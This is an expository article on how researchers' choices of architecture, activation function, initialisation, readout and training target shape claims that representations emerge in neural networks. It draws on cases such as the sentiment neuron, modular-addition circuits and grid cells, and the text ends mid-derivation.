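# Researcher Degrees of Freedom in Claims That Representations Emerge in Trained Neural Networks

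## What a claim of emergence says and where choices enter

An emergence claim is the claim that training an artificial neural network on some task produced an internal representation that the researcher did not build in. Neuroscientists have made such claims about grid cells, neurons that fire at the points of a triangular lattice as an animal explores a space, after finding similar units in networks that learned to track position. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have made them about representations of board games, geography and the sentiment of text. Every such claim follows many decisions about how to build the network, what to train it on and how to look inside it. Methodologists call the defensible options for these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. Some of these options can produce the reported representation, or the appearance of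 one, whatever the task.

### Networks and representations

A neural network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to later units. The arrangement of units and connections is the network's architecture.

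Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a loss function measures how far its output is from the training target, and an optimisation algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats thousands or millions of times. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in seed can end in different solutions. In the usual set-up, the loss scores only the output, not the units in between, which is why researchers take notice when they find a recognisable pattern among those units.

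Here, activity represents a variable, such as an animal's position or a writer's mood, when it carries information about that variable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this precise. They split the network's function at an intermediate layer, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ turns the input into internal activity and f₂ turns that activity into the output. A process of observation, α, produces the input from the state of the world, w. The layer contains a model of the world if a simple function g of its activity equals a simple description φ of the world, at least to a good approximation: g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every w.

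That definition depends heavily on what counts as "simple." If g could be any function, any activity that preserves the input would count as a model of anything computable from the input, even though the computing would happen in g rather than in the network. Researchers therefore have to choose a restriction on g, and they commonly limit it to linear functions or to the activation of a single unit. Their choice can determine whether the network counts as having the representation.

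### One example, four claims

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. The training target contained no sentiment labels. When they fitted classifiers to the network's activations, they found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The "sentiment neuron" became a standard example of emergence, and this example combines four claims that need different evidence.

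The weakest claim is that sentiment is *present*, meaning that it can be read from the network's activity. Supporting this claim requires a simple readout that predicts sentiment on held-out data, which the IMDB result provides. That result does not show that sentiment is located in one place. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), used 100 random neurons in the same kind of classifier and got better results than with the sentiment neuron.

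To show that a representation is *learned*, a researcher has to compare the trained network with the same network before training. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so texts with different words still produce different activity, and a probe (a simple model trained to predict a variable from internal activity) can exploit the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights predicted this same variable, the sentiment of film reviews, better than chance. Radford and colleagues' accuracy tables compare their network with other published systems, which shows how good the representation is but not how much of it an untrained network would have supplied.

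Li and colleagues apply a different test, calling a variable "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the raw input already yields it. On IMDB, an earlier classifier using short word sequences reached 91.87% accuracy, within half a point of the sentiment unit. Whether the unit passes therefore depends on whether a weighted count of very many word sequences is "simple". The unit compresses sentiment into one number, which is some kind of achievement, but sentiment was already fairly easy to extract from the text of the reviews.

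The third claim is that the representation is *due to the task*, here next-byte prediction, and not to some other choice. Testing this requires varying those choices. The representation should survive changes to the architecture, the seed and the data, and disappear when the task changes. Radford and colleagues disclose that they picked a corpus resembling their sentiment tests because earlier models trained on novels had done poorly on product reviews. Their result, which comes from a single network, therefore better supports a claim about predicting the next byte of product reviews than one about next-byte prediction in general. In their favour, they chose the architecture by how well small versions predicted text, not by how well they classified sentiment. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single direction in activation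 space captures most of the sentiment information across a range of language models. Because a direction is a weighted combination of units, this supports the general finding that language models learn to represent sentiment, but not the claim that a single neuron does so.

Last, the network may or may not use the representation. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the representation and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative to match. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit and found that a classifier could detect sentiment almost as well without it, and sometimes better. These results are compatible because the unit can steer the text even if other units carry much of the same information.

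Li and colleagues also require that the variable not be a simple function of the network's output, a condition they call "emergent." A network trained to classify sentiment will represent sentiment internally, so finding it there is unsurprising. They distinguish this sense of the word from another common one, in which an ability appears suddenly during training. A claim that a representation is emergent need not involve a sudden change.

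### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more data, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and what to control for. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found cut-offs for a "too fast" response that included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

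To show what such freedom allows, they ran a real experiment in which 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. By selecting their analyses, including adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles song had made listeners nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

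The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose there is no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. One analysis stays clean with probability 0.95. Twenty independent analyses all stay clean with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

At a 5% threshold, fourteen independent analyses are enough to push the chance of at least one false positive past 50%. Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, and their overlap lowers that chance. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who measures two correlated outcomes and tests each of them and their average. This produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. But the number of possible analyses multiplies when choices are combined. When the simulated researcher could also collect more participants,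 control for gender and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

None of this takes bad faith. Simmons and colleagues put it down to ambiguity about the best analysis together with a wish to find something, and in a later retrospective, *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they counted themselves among the researchers who had dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. (They now favour preregistration, a written plan that predates the data.)

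Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis. They distinguish a test fixed in advance from one whose details depend on the data, written T(y; φ(y)), where the data y are both tested and used to make the analytic decisions φ. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at mathematics problems about health care or about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees one of these patterns, finds it sensible and tests it has run one test, but would have run another had the data come out differently, and the p-value does not account for that. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the published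 version of the argument, they write that in such a garden "whatever route you take seems predetermined".

Running only one analysis does not rule out researcher degrees of freedom unless the researcher would have run the same analysis on other data. The same is true of research on neural networks. A researcher can report that a network has a map of space after finding a unit with a lattice-like firing pattern, a unit that fires near walls, or a linear readout of coordinates from a whole layer.

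The fields differ, though. Gelman and Loken note that multiplicity does little harm where effects are large, samples are big and measurement is precise, and network experiments often meet all three conditions. An accuracy of 92.30% on thousands of reviews is not a sampling fluke. But more data cannot remove a bias that a choice introduces every time. If an encoding of the training target forces a certain pattern on the units, that pattern will appear in every rerun and have strong statistical support.

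### Where the choices lie

A psychologist takes participants as they come. A researcher who trains networks builds the participant too, so the choices begin before there is anything to measure. In the order in which they arise:

1. Architecture: the kind and number of units, their connections, the function each unit applies and the starting weights. Some architectures favour certain patterns on almost any task.
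2. Training target: what the network must output, and in what encoding. A position can be two coordinates, or the activity of several hundred simulated cells that each prefer one spot. The second encoding brings a good deal of spatial structure with it.
3. Readout: the method that says what the trained network represents, such as a tuning score for single units, a probe, or a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activity as a few active items from a large learned dictionary.
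4. Threshold: how high a score must be, and how many units must reach it. If each of 4,096 units had a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 205 would pass.
5. Comparison: chance, the raw input, an untrained network, a rival model or recordings from a brain. The same score can look impressive beside one and ordinary beside another.
6. Reporting: which seeds, layers, tasks and failed variants the paper describes.

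With three reasonable options at each of the six points, there would be 3⁶ = 729 versions of the study. Nobody runs them all, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a large grid for circuit discovery, a kind of readout that looks for the subset of a network's connections responsible for a behaviour. The study examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. Every setting came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and 73.2% of pairs among these led to different statements about how the model works. The most common statement was that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it occurs in late layers. These differences came entirely from the analysis, since the network was the same throughout. The study covers only one model and one task, and Mahale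 also found the circuits more consistent than random ones of equal size, so the method was detecting some structure in the network.

### When emergence is informative

A representation that appears in a trained network is evidence for a hypothesis about the task only so far as it was unlikely to appear otherwise. Bayes' rule says how far: the odds in favour of the hypothesis rise by the ratio

P(result | the task produces it) / P(result | the other choices alone would produce it).

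Suppose the first probability is 0.9. The odds rise eighteenfold if the architecture, target encoding and readout would have given the same result 5% of the time anyway, but only by an eighth if they would have given it 80% of the time. In the second case, even a striking finding is almost worthless as evidence about the task.

The second probability is hard to judge from a finished paper, and it grows when researchers know in advance what to look for. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) make this point in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* about grid cells, which neuroscientists had described in rats long before anyone reported them in networks. They trained more than 11,000 networks, most of which learned to track position without forming grids, and concluded that such models would very probably not have predicted grid cells if nobody had known of them. Researchers who know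 what result to expect can keep making adjustments until they get it, and regard each adjustment as fixing a bug.

### Two gaps between a representation and an objective

Schaeffer and colleagues also identify two gaps in the reasoning from networks to brains. In this reasoning, researchers usually train a network on objective L, find that its units have come to resemble neurons, and conclude that the brain optimises L.

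One gap is that many losses can share a solution. The early model for emergence claims illustrates it well. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width at a particular place. They wrote small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, I ≈ Σ aᵢφᵢ, and adjusted the patterns φᵢ to minimise

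E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term penalises loss of information about the image. The second penalises activity spread over many coefficients, which favours representing the image with a few strong ones. λ sets the balance between the terms, and σ is a scaling constant. Starting from random patterns, the procedure produced localised, oriented edge detectors much like simple cells.

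Olshausen and Field tried three forms of the penalty S and got similar results, checked on artificial images that the method recovers sparse structure known to be there, and claimed only that the two objectives are sufficient. They also remarked that several other algorithms might give the same result. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed why. Sparse coding, independent component analysis (which seeks statistically independent signals) and several models of synaptic plasticity all reduce to one rule, Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx), in which a connection changes in proportion to its input x times some nonlinear function f of the unit's total input. On natural images, after standard preprocessing, a wide range of functions f produced oriented edge detectors, and sparse network activity was unnecessary. The edge detectors are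 really learned, but we can learn much more from them about photographs than about whether the visual cortex maximises sparseness.

The other gap is the converse, that one loss can have many solutions. Even if a researcher trained a network on the brain's true objective, the network could reach a different minimum, because the brain's solution is constrained by energy, cell numbers and evolutionary history, and the network's by its architecture and optimiser. A failure to find the expected cells therefore does not refute the objective either.

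This gap is wider for some claims than for others. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a task can force some representation on anything that solves it. A system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some internal variable for round red objects, so it is reasonable to expect that variable in both networks and animals. But the task does not determine how the variable is spread over individual units, since the same few quantities can map onto thousands of units in countless ways that serve the task equally well. Claims about the tuning of single units, such as grid cells, are therefore much more sensitive to the researcher's other choices than claims about what a whole population of units encodes.

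## Choosing the architecture, activation function and initialisation

Before training a network, a researcher has to choose its activation function, the function that each unit applies to its summed input. Two common choices are tanh, which squeezes any input into the range between −1 and 1, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks of both kinds can usually learn the same tasks. However, experiments that vary the activation function while keeping the task fixed show that it affects both the tuning of single units and the geometry of a layer's activity, meaning which inputs produce similar activity. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025) reports that neuroscientists commonly assume the opposite, that the choice makes no difference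 to the mechanism that emerges.

### Why tanh and ReLU units favour different geometries

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of random inputs into two classes of two clusters each. The task did not require networks to distinguish between clusters in the same class. The tanh networks largely stopped distinguishing them, and their hidden activity came to mirror the two labels. The ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement of the inputs. A linear classifier could decode the class from both kinds of network. But as training went on, other groupings of the four clusters, which were not used in training, became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder from the tanh networks.

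The difference comes from the slope of the activation function. If a hidden unit has input weights w, one step of training changes them by

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the i-th input, εᵢ combines the network's error on that input with the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope at the unit's current total input. A ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent, so the unit learns only from inputs it already responds to. If its random starting weights give it a slight preference for one cluster, training strengthens that preference. A tanh unit is steepest at zero and flattens towards both extremes: its slope is 1 at a total input of 0 but only about 0.07 at 2. A cluster that already drives the unit strongly therefore loses its influence on the weights, and the other cluster in the same class catches up.

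If this explanation is right, flattening at both ends should matter more than negative output. Alleman and colleagues tested this with the function min(max(x, 0), 1), which flattens at both ends but is never negative. The networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

The effect also depends on the task. When each class's clusters sat at opposite corners of a square, a single hidden layer could not align its activity with the labels, and the choice of activation function made little difference. Heavy noise during training made tanh networks more like ReLU networks. The difference between the two also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, though its size varied. So if a tanh network's representation of a category closely matches the labels, tanh may be part of the reason.

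### Different circuits for the same task

Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves at every time step, and neuroscientists use them to model how brain circuits compute over time. Tolmachev and Engel trained 100 recurrent networks for each of six designs. The designs used ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units (a sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1), each with and without the rule that every unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory. On each trial, the network received a motion signal, a colour signal and a cue showing which signal was relevant, and had to report whether that signal pointed left or right.

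To see how the networks ignored the irrelevant signal, Tolmachev and Engel fitted much smaller circuits to the ten best networks of each design, requiring the circuits to reproduce the networks' activity and output. The small circuits captured between 71% and 92% of the variance in activity, depending on the design. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibited the nodes that carried the irrelevant signal. In tanh networks, it pushed those nodes to the top of their range, where further input could not change them.

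These mechanisms should produce different errors. An irrelevant signal stronger than any in training should overcome the inhibition in a ReLU network but have no effect on a tanh network, whose nodes are already at their limit. Simulations confirmed both predictions. This is good evidence that the circuits differ, because the difference appears in the networks' behaviour, not only in plots of their activity. A test within the training range would have missed this difference.

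On this task, sigmoid networks resembled ReLU networks, although Alleman and colleagues' result suggests they should resemble tanh networks, since a sigmoid also flattens at both ends. On two other tasks, sigmoid networks often differed from ReLU networks as much as from tanh ones. Tolmachev and Engel conclude that the similarity between two activation functions depends on the task. If so, a researcher cannot look up the effect of the choice and correct for it, but has to train networks with both functions.

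*Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) lists several studies, some of them on grid cells, that tried more than one activation function and reported no notable change, though other work on grid cells disagrees. The same list includes a study that used tanh for most of its results but ReLU where it looked for sparse, localised, non-negative activity like that of place cells, which are neurons that each fire at a particular location. Using ReLU there is sensible if the aim is to model place cells, but it makes their appearance weaker evidence about the effect of the task.

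### Clusters of specialised units

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) revisits an earlier claim that a recurrent network trained on 20 cognitive tasks at once divides its units into clusters, each specialised for a process that several tasks share. The experiment behind that claim covered 256 combinations of settings, and the activation function affected the number of clusters more than any other setting. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smoothed ReLU) units formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh units, or with a tanh cut off at zero, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

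Results from Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the clusters depend on the tasks as well as the units, although they first appear to be due to the units alone. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks under 48 combinations of settings. In tanh networks, they found similar groupings along combinations of units, which the earlier method could not detect because it sorts single units by their tuning. Untrained networks matched the pattern less well, which indicates that training produced it.

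Their explanation is that computations that might interfere with one another tend to use orthogonal patterns of activity, meaning patterns x and y for which Σ xᵢyᵢ = 0. If no unit can be negative, every term in that sum must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns and the units form separate clusters. Tanh units can be negative, so orthogonal patterns can share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. This explains the contrast between ReLU and tanh well, but it doesn't explain why the tanh cut off at zero, which is also never negative, produced few clusters.

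The evidence therefore supports the claim that these tasks lead networks to reuse computations, but the tasks lead to dedicated groups of units only with some activation functions.

### Initial weights: lazy and rich training

The typical size of the random starting weights is another choice. It can decide whether the hidden units change much at all. A network with two units is enough to show why. Let its output be a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x, where x is the input, w₁ and w₂ are the input weights and a₁ and a₂ the output weights, and let the training target be x itself. Set w₁ = w₂ = a₁ = s and a₂ = −s, so that the two units cancel and the output starts at zero for any s. Gradient descent in small steps then multiplies both weights of the first unit by a common factor g and divides both weights of the second by g, until

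s²(g² − 1/g²) = 1.

With large initial weights, s = 10, the solution is g ≈ 1.0025, so the network learns the task by changing each weight by about a quarter of one per cent. With small initial weights, s = 0.1, the solution is g ≈ 10. The first unit's weights grow from 0.1 to 1 and the second's shrink to 0.01, so the first unit produces nearly all of the output. Both trained networks compute the same function, but only the one that started with small weights has developed what a researcher would call specialisation.

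Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich, or feature learning. In the lazy regime, the output depends so steeply on the weights that tiny adjustments are enough to learn the task, and each hidden unit keeps roughly the tuning it had at random initialisation. In the rich regime, the weights must change substantially, and the structure of the task can reshape the units' tuning. Under common ways of scaling the weights, very wide layers also push training towards the lazy regime, because small changes in many units can add up.

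The training regime affects two of the four claims about a representation. A lazy network may carry a variable that a probe can read, but the network has not learned that representation. If a lazy network lacks some expected structure, that is only weak evidence that the task doesn't produce it, since the same task might produce the structure when training starts from smaller weights.

Initial weights also affect what a network represents after rich training, where ReLU units can amplify their initial random preferences. Tolmachev and Engel found that activity and unit tuning already differed between activation functions in randomly initialised networks, and that training enlarged the differences. Comparing a trained tanh network with an untrained ReLU network would therefore confuse the effect of training with the effect of the activation function. The untrained control has to share the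 trained network's architecture and initialisation.

### Modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues had analysed a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, trained on this task and found that it computed the sum by adding angles. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in the input, using weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using a modulus of 59, that changing the attention layer leads to a different algorithm.

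Both algorithms first place each number a on a circle at an angle of 30a degrees. The number's coordinates are (cos 30a°, sin 30a°), so 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5).

The Clock algorithm then adds the angles. Writing A and B for the angles of the two numbers, the network multiplies their coordinates according to the standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

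sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees, the position of 2. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(30°(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions instead, here (x, y) = (−0.43, −0.25). The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre of the circle, though not all on the same side of it. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. To identify the line whichever side the midpoint is on, the network uses absolute values. In the simplest version,

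α = |x| − |y| = 0.18

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.35.

The point (α, β) lies at about 63 degrees, again nearest to 2. The score of a candidate c is α cos 30c° + β sin 30c°, which is 0.40 for 2, 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1. Trained networks use a similar but more complicated combination.

The Pizza score is approximately

|cos(15°(a − b))| × cos(30°(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor falls to zero when they are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, so the algorithm cannot tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, and a network also combines several circles with different spacings, so that pairs that cause trouble on one circle can be told apart on another.

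The Clock algorithm needs products of its two inputs, which attention can compute. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both learned the task perfectly. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula requires. When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

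They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. A researcher who had trained only one of these designs would naturally have concluded that modular addition produces that design's algorithm.

However, the contrast leaves out most of the networks. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, 34.31% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

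### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm at a higher level of description. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 together determine its remainder modulo 12. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same, so 9 + 5 equals 2 modulo 12.

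McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar but approximate. Each hidden unit's response to the input numbers is a wave of some frequency, so the unit is active for one group of possible answers and inactive for the rest. Units that share a frequency narrow the answer down, as a single remainder does, and the network adds up the evidence from several frequencies. They proved that, if the units are such waves, the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clocks, Pizzas and plain feedforward networks all fitted that prediction. When they replaced first-layer units with ideal waves, accuracy held up in most of the settings they tried.

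Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, treated all the units that belong to one representation as a single object. They compared hundreds of circuits this way and found that the representations in fixed-attention and trainable-attention networks have equivalent shapes. On this view, earlier researchers saw two algorithms because they looked at individual units and weights.

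Much of the dispute is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features in very different ways, so Zhong and colleagues' measurements remain valid. The claim that modular addition makes networks multiply their inputs fails when the architecture changes, but the claim that it makes them encode numbers as waves of several frequencies holds up much better.

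The level of description is also a degree of freedom, because at a coarse enough level all successful networks are alike in that they do modular addition. McCracken and colleagues' account is more informative than that, since the logarithmic prediction could have failed. But they had expected networks to use exact remainders, and they widened their hypothesis to include approximate ones after finding that many of the learned frequencies did not divide the modulus.

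Architecture affects how many frequencies a network learns. With one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, networks learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies possible for a modulus n, or 29 when n is 59. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable encoding of the inputs reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### What different architectures have in common

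The broadest evidence for shared solutions comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues' *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained networks with every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations, this gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

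The geometry of activity varied systematically with both architecture and activation function. On a standard similarity measure, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. Researchers who use such a measure to show that two systems have learned the same thing may mostly be measuring how similar their activation functions are.

The networks' fixed points were much more alike. A fixed point is a state in which activity stays constant while the input is constant. In one task, a network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, so there were 2³ = 8 possible memories. The networks solved it with one stable fixed point for each memory and unstable fixed points that routed activity between them. The map of which points led to which was nearly the same across architectures. To compare the maps, Maheswaranathan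 and colleagues had to discard the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, so the figures slightly overstate the agreement.

The arrangement of fixed points differed between ReLU and tanh networks on a task that required summing one of two noisy signals. Tolmachev and Engel add that a map of this arrangement shows only how fixed points connect, not where they lie. Networks with the same map can still use different circuits and respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

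The structure that a task requires of any solution found by ordinary training tends to stay the same when the architecture changes. This structure includes how many things the network must remember, what leads to what, and which computations several tasks can share. The tuning of single units, the geometry of the layer, the number of features and the behaviour outside the training range are much less stable.

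Even the stable properties may depend partly on the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty on activity that a linear function could predict from earlier solutions. On every task tested, the new networks stored information in patterns that changed over time instead of using the usual fixed points. Some performed better than the usual solutions on difficult unfamiliar conditions. The tasks therefore do not require fixed points, although standard training tends to produce them.

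### Differences between runs

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions on several tasks, though these fell into a handful of types. The networks' outputs matched on the training conditions, so accuracy on those conditions could not distinguish the solutions.

Recent work on rhythms shows the same mixture of stable and unstable features. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on one task with one loss function developed several internal structures. The units that generated the slow theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the others from run to run, while other parts of the organisation varied. A researcher who trained only one network could not have told which of these features would recur.

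## Choosing the training target: the dispute over grid cells

After settling the architecture, a researcher chooses what the network should output and how to encode it. Networks can learn to output an animal's position accurately either as two coordinates or as the activity of simulated place cells, but the encoding strongly affects whether their internal units look like grid cells. Neuroscientists have argued since 2022 about what this means for the claim that grid cells emerge from learning to navigate.

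### Grid cells and the original claims

Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the place cells of the hippocampus. They fire on a triangular lattice, which the literature usually calls hexagonal because each point has six neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice spacing and orientation and differ only in the lattice's position, so together they cover the room. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

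Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If they are right, a network trained to path-integrate might develop grid cells too. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, trained networks to turn velocities into x and y coordinates. They found units with lattice-like maps, although the lattices were often square. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a larger network to predict place cell activity and wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

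Sorscher, Mel and colleagues then gave a mathematical account of why lattices form in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and a longer version in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their network receives velocities, passes them through 4,096 recurrent units and has to output the activity of 512 simulated place cells. When the recurrent units were ReLUs, many of them developed highly regular hexagonal lattices. They also criticised the earlier results, reporting that the units of Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise and that the network lost track of position once the simulated animal walked beyond the walls of its training arena.

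These papers differ in their details, but they all attribute the lattices mainly to the training task, path integration.

### Which targets produced grids

Schaeffer and colleagues tested that claim with their 2022 sweep of more than 11,000 networks, most of which learned to track position without forming grids. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities from a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to report where the animal was. The sweep covered four recurrent architectures, four activation functions, several optimisers and five ways of encoding position:

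- Cartesian targets, meaning the x and y coordinates.
- Polar targets, meaning distance and direction.
- Gaussian targets, in which each simulated place cell has one smooth bump of activity around its preferred location.
- Difference-of-Gaussians targets, which subtract a wide bump from a narrow one, so that each cell is excited near its centre and inhibited in a ring around it. Neuroscientists call this shape centre-surround.
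- Difference-of-softmaxes targets, which look almost the same, except that each bump is divided by the sum of such bumps over all cells before the subtraction.

A network passed the task if its average position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The grid score measures the hexagonal symmetry of a unit's map. This criterion is lenient because a unit can reach a high score without having a true lattice.

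Networks trained on Cartesian, polar or Gaussian targets did not develop hexagonal or square lattices. Lattices appeared with the difference-of-softmaxes target and, rarely, with a difference-of-Gaussians target that closely resembled it.

The overall share of networks with grids means little by itself, because it depends on which settings the sweep covered and there is no natural way to sample "a network trained to path-integrate" at random. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have raised the share. The comparison between target encodings is much better evidence. The task stayed the same and networks solved it with every encoding, but whether lattices appeared depended on the encoding.

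### How a target selects a wavelength

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains this dependence. It leaves out the recurrent network and considers a single hidden unit whose activity at position x is g(x). Through its output weights, the unit has to help reproduce the place cell activities pᵢ(x). Define

C(x, x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x′),

which measures how similar the place cells' activity is at two positions. If training minimises squared error and the output weights are always at their best values, the unit's map changes according to

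dg/dt = Cg − λg,

where λ is a constant that keeps the map from growing without limit.

If the place cells cover the room evenly and all have the same shape, the similarity C depends only on the distance between two positions, and any map g can be split into waves that grow independently. A wave's growth rate depends on the target's power at that wave's frequency, |p̃(k)|², where p̃ is the Fourier transform of one place cell's activity and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The wave with the most power eventually dominates the map.

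For a difference of Gaussians with amplitudes A and B and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the activity at distance r from the cell's centre is

p(r) = A exp(−r²/2σ₁²) − B exp(−r²/2σ₂²).

In two dimensions, the Fourier transform of exp(−r²/2σ²) is 2πσ² exp(−σ²k²/2), so

p̃(k) = 2π [Aσ₁² exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − Bσ₂² exp(−σ₂²k²/2)].

The widths that worked best in the sweep were σ₁ = 0.12 m and σ₂ = 0.24 m, whose squares are 0.0144 and 0.0576. At zero frequency, both exponentials equal 1, so p̃(0) = 2π(0.0144A − 0.0576B).

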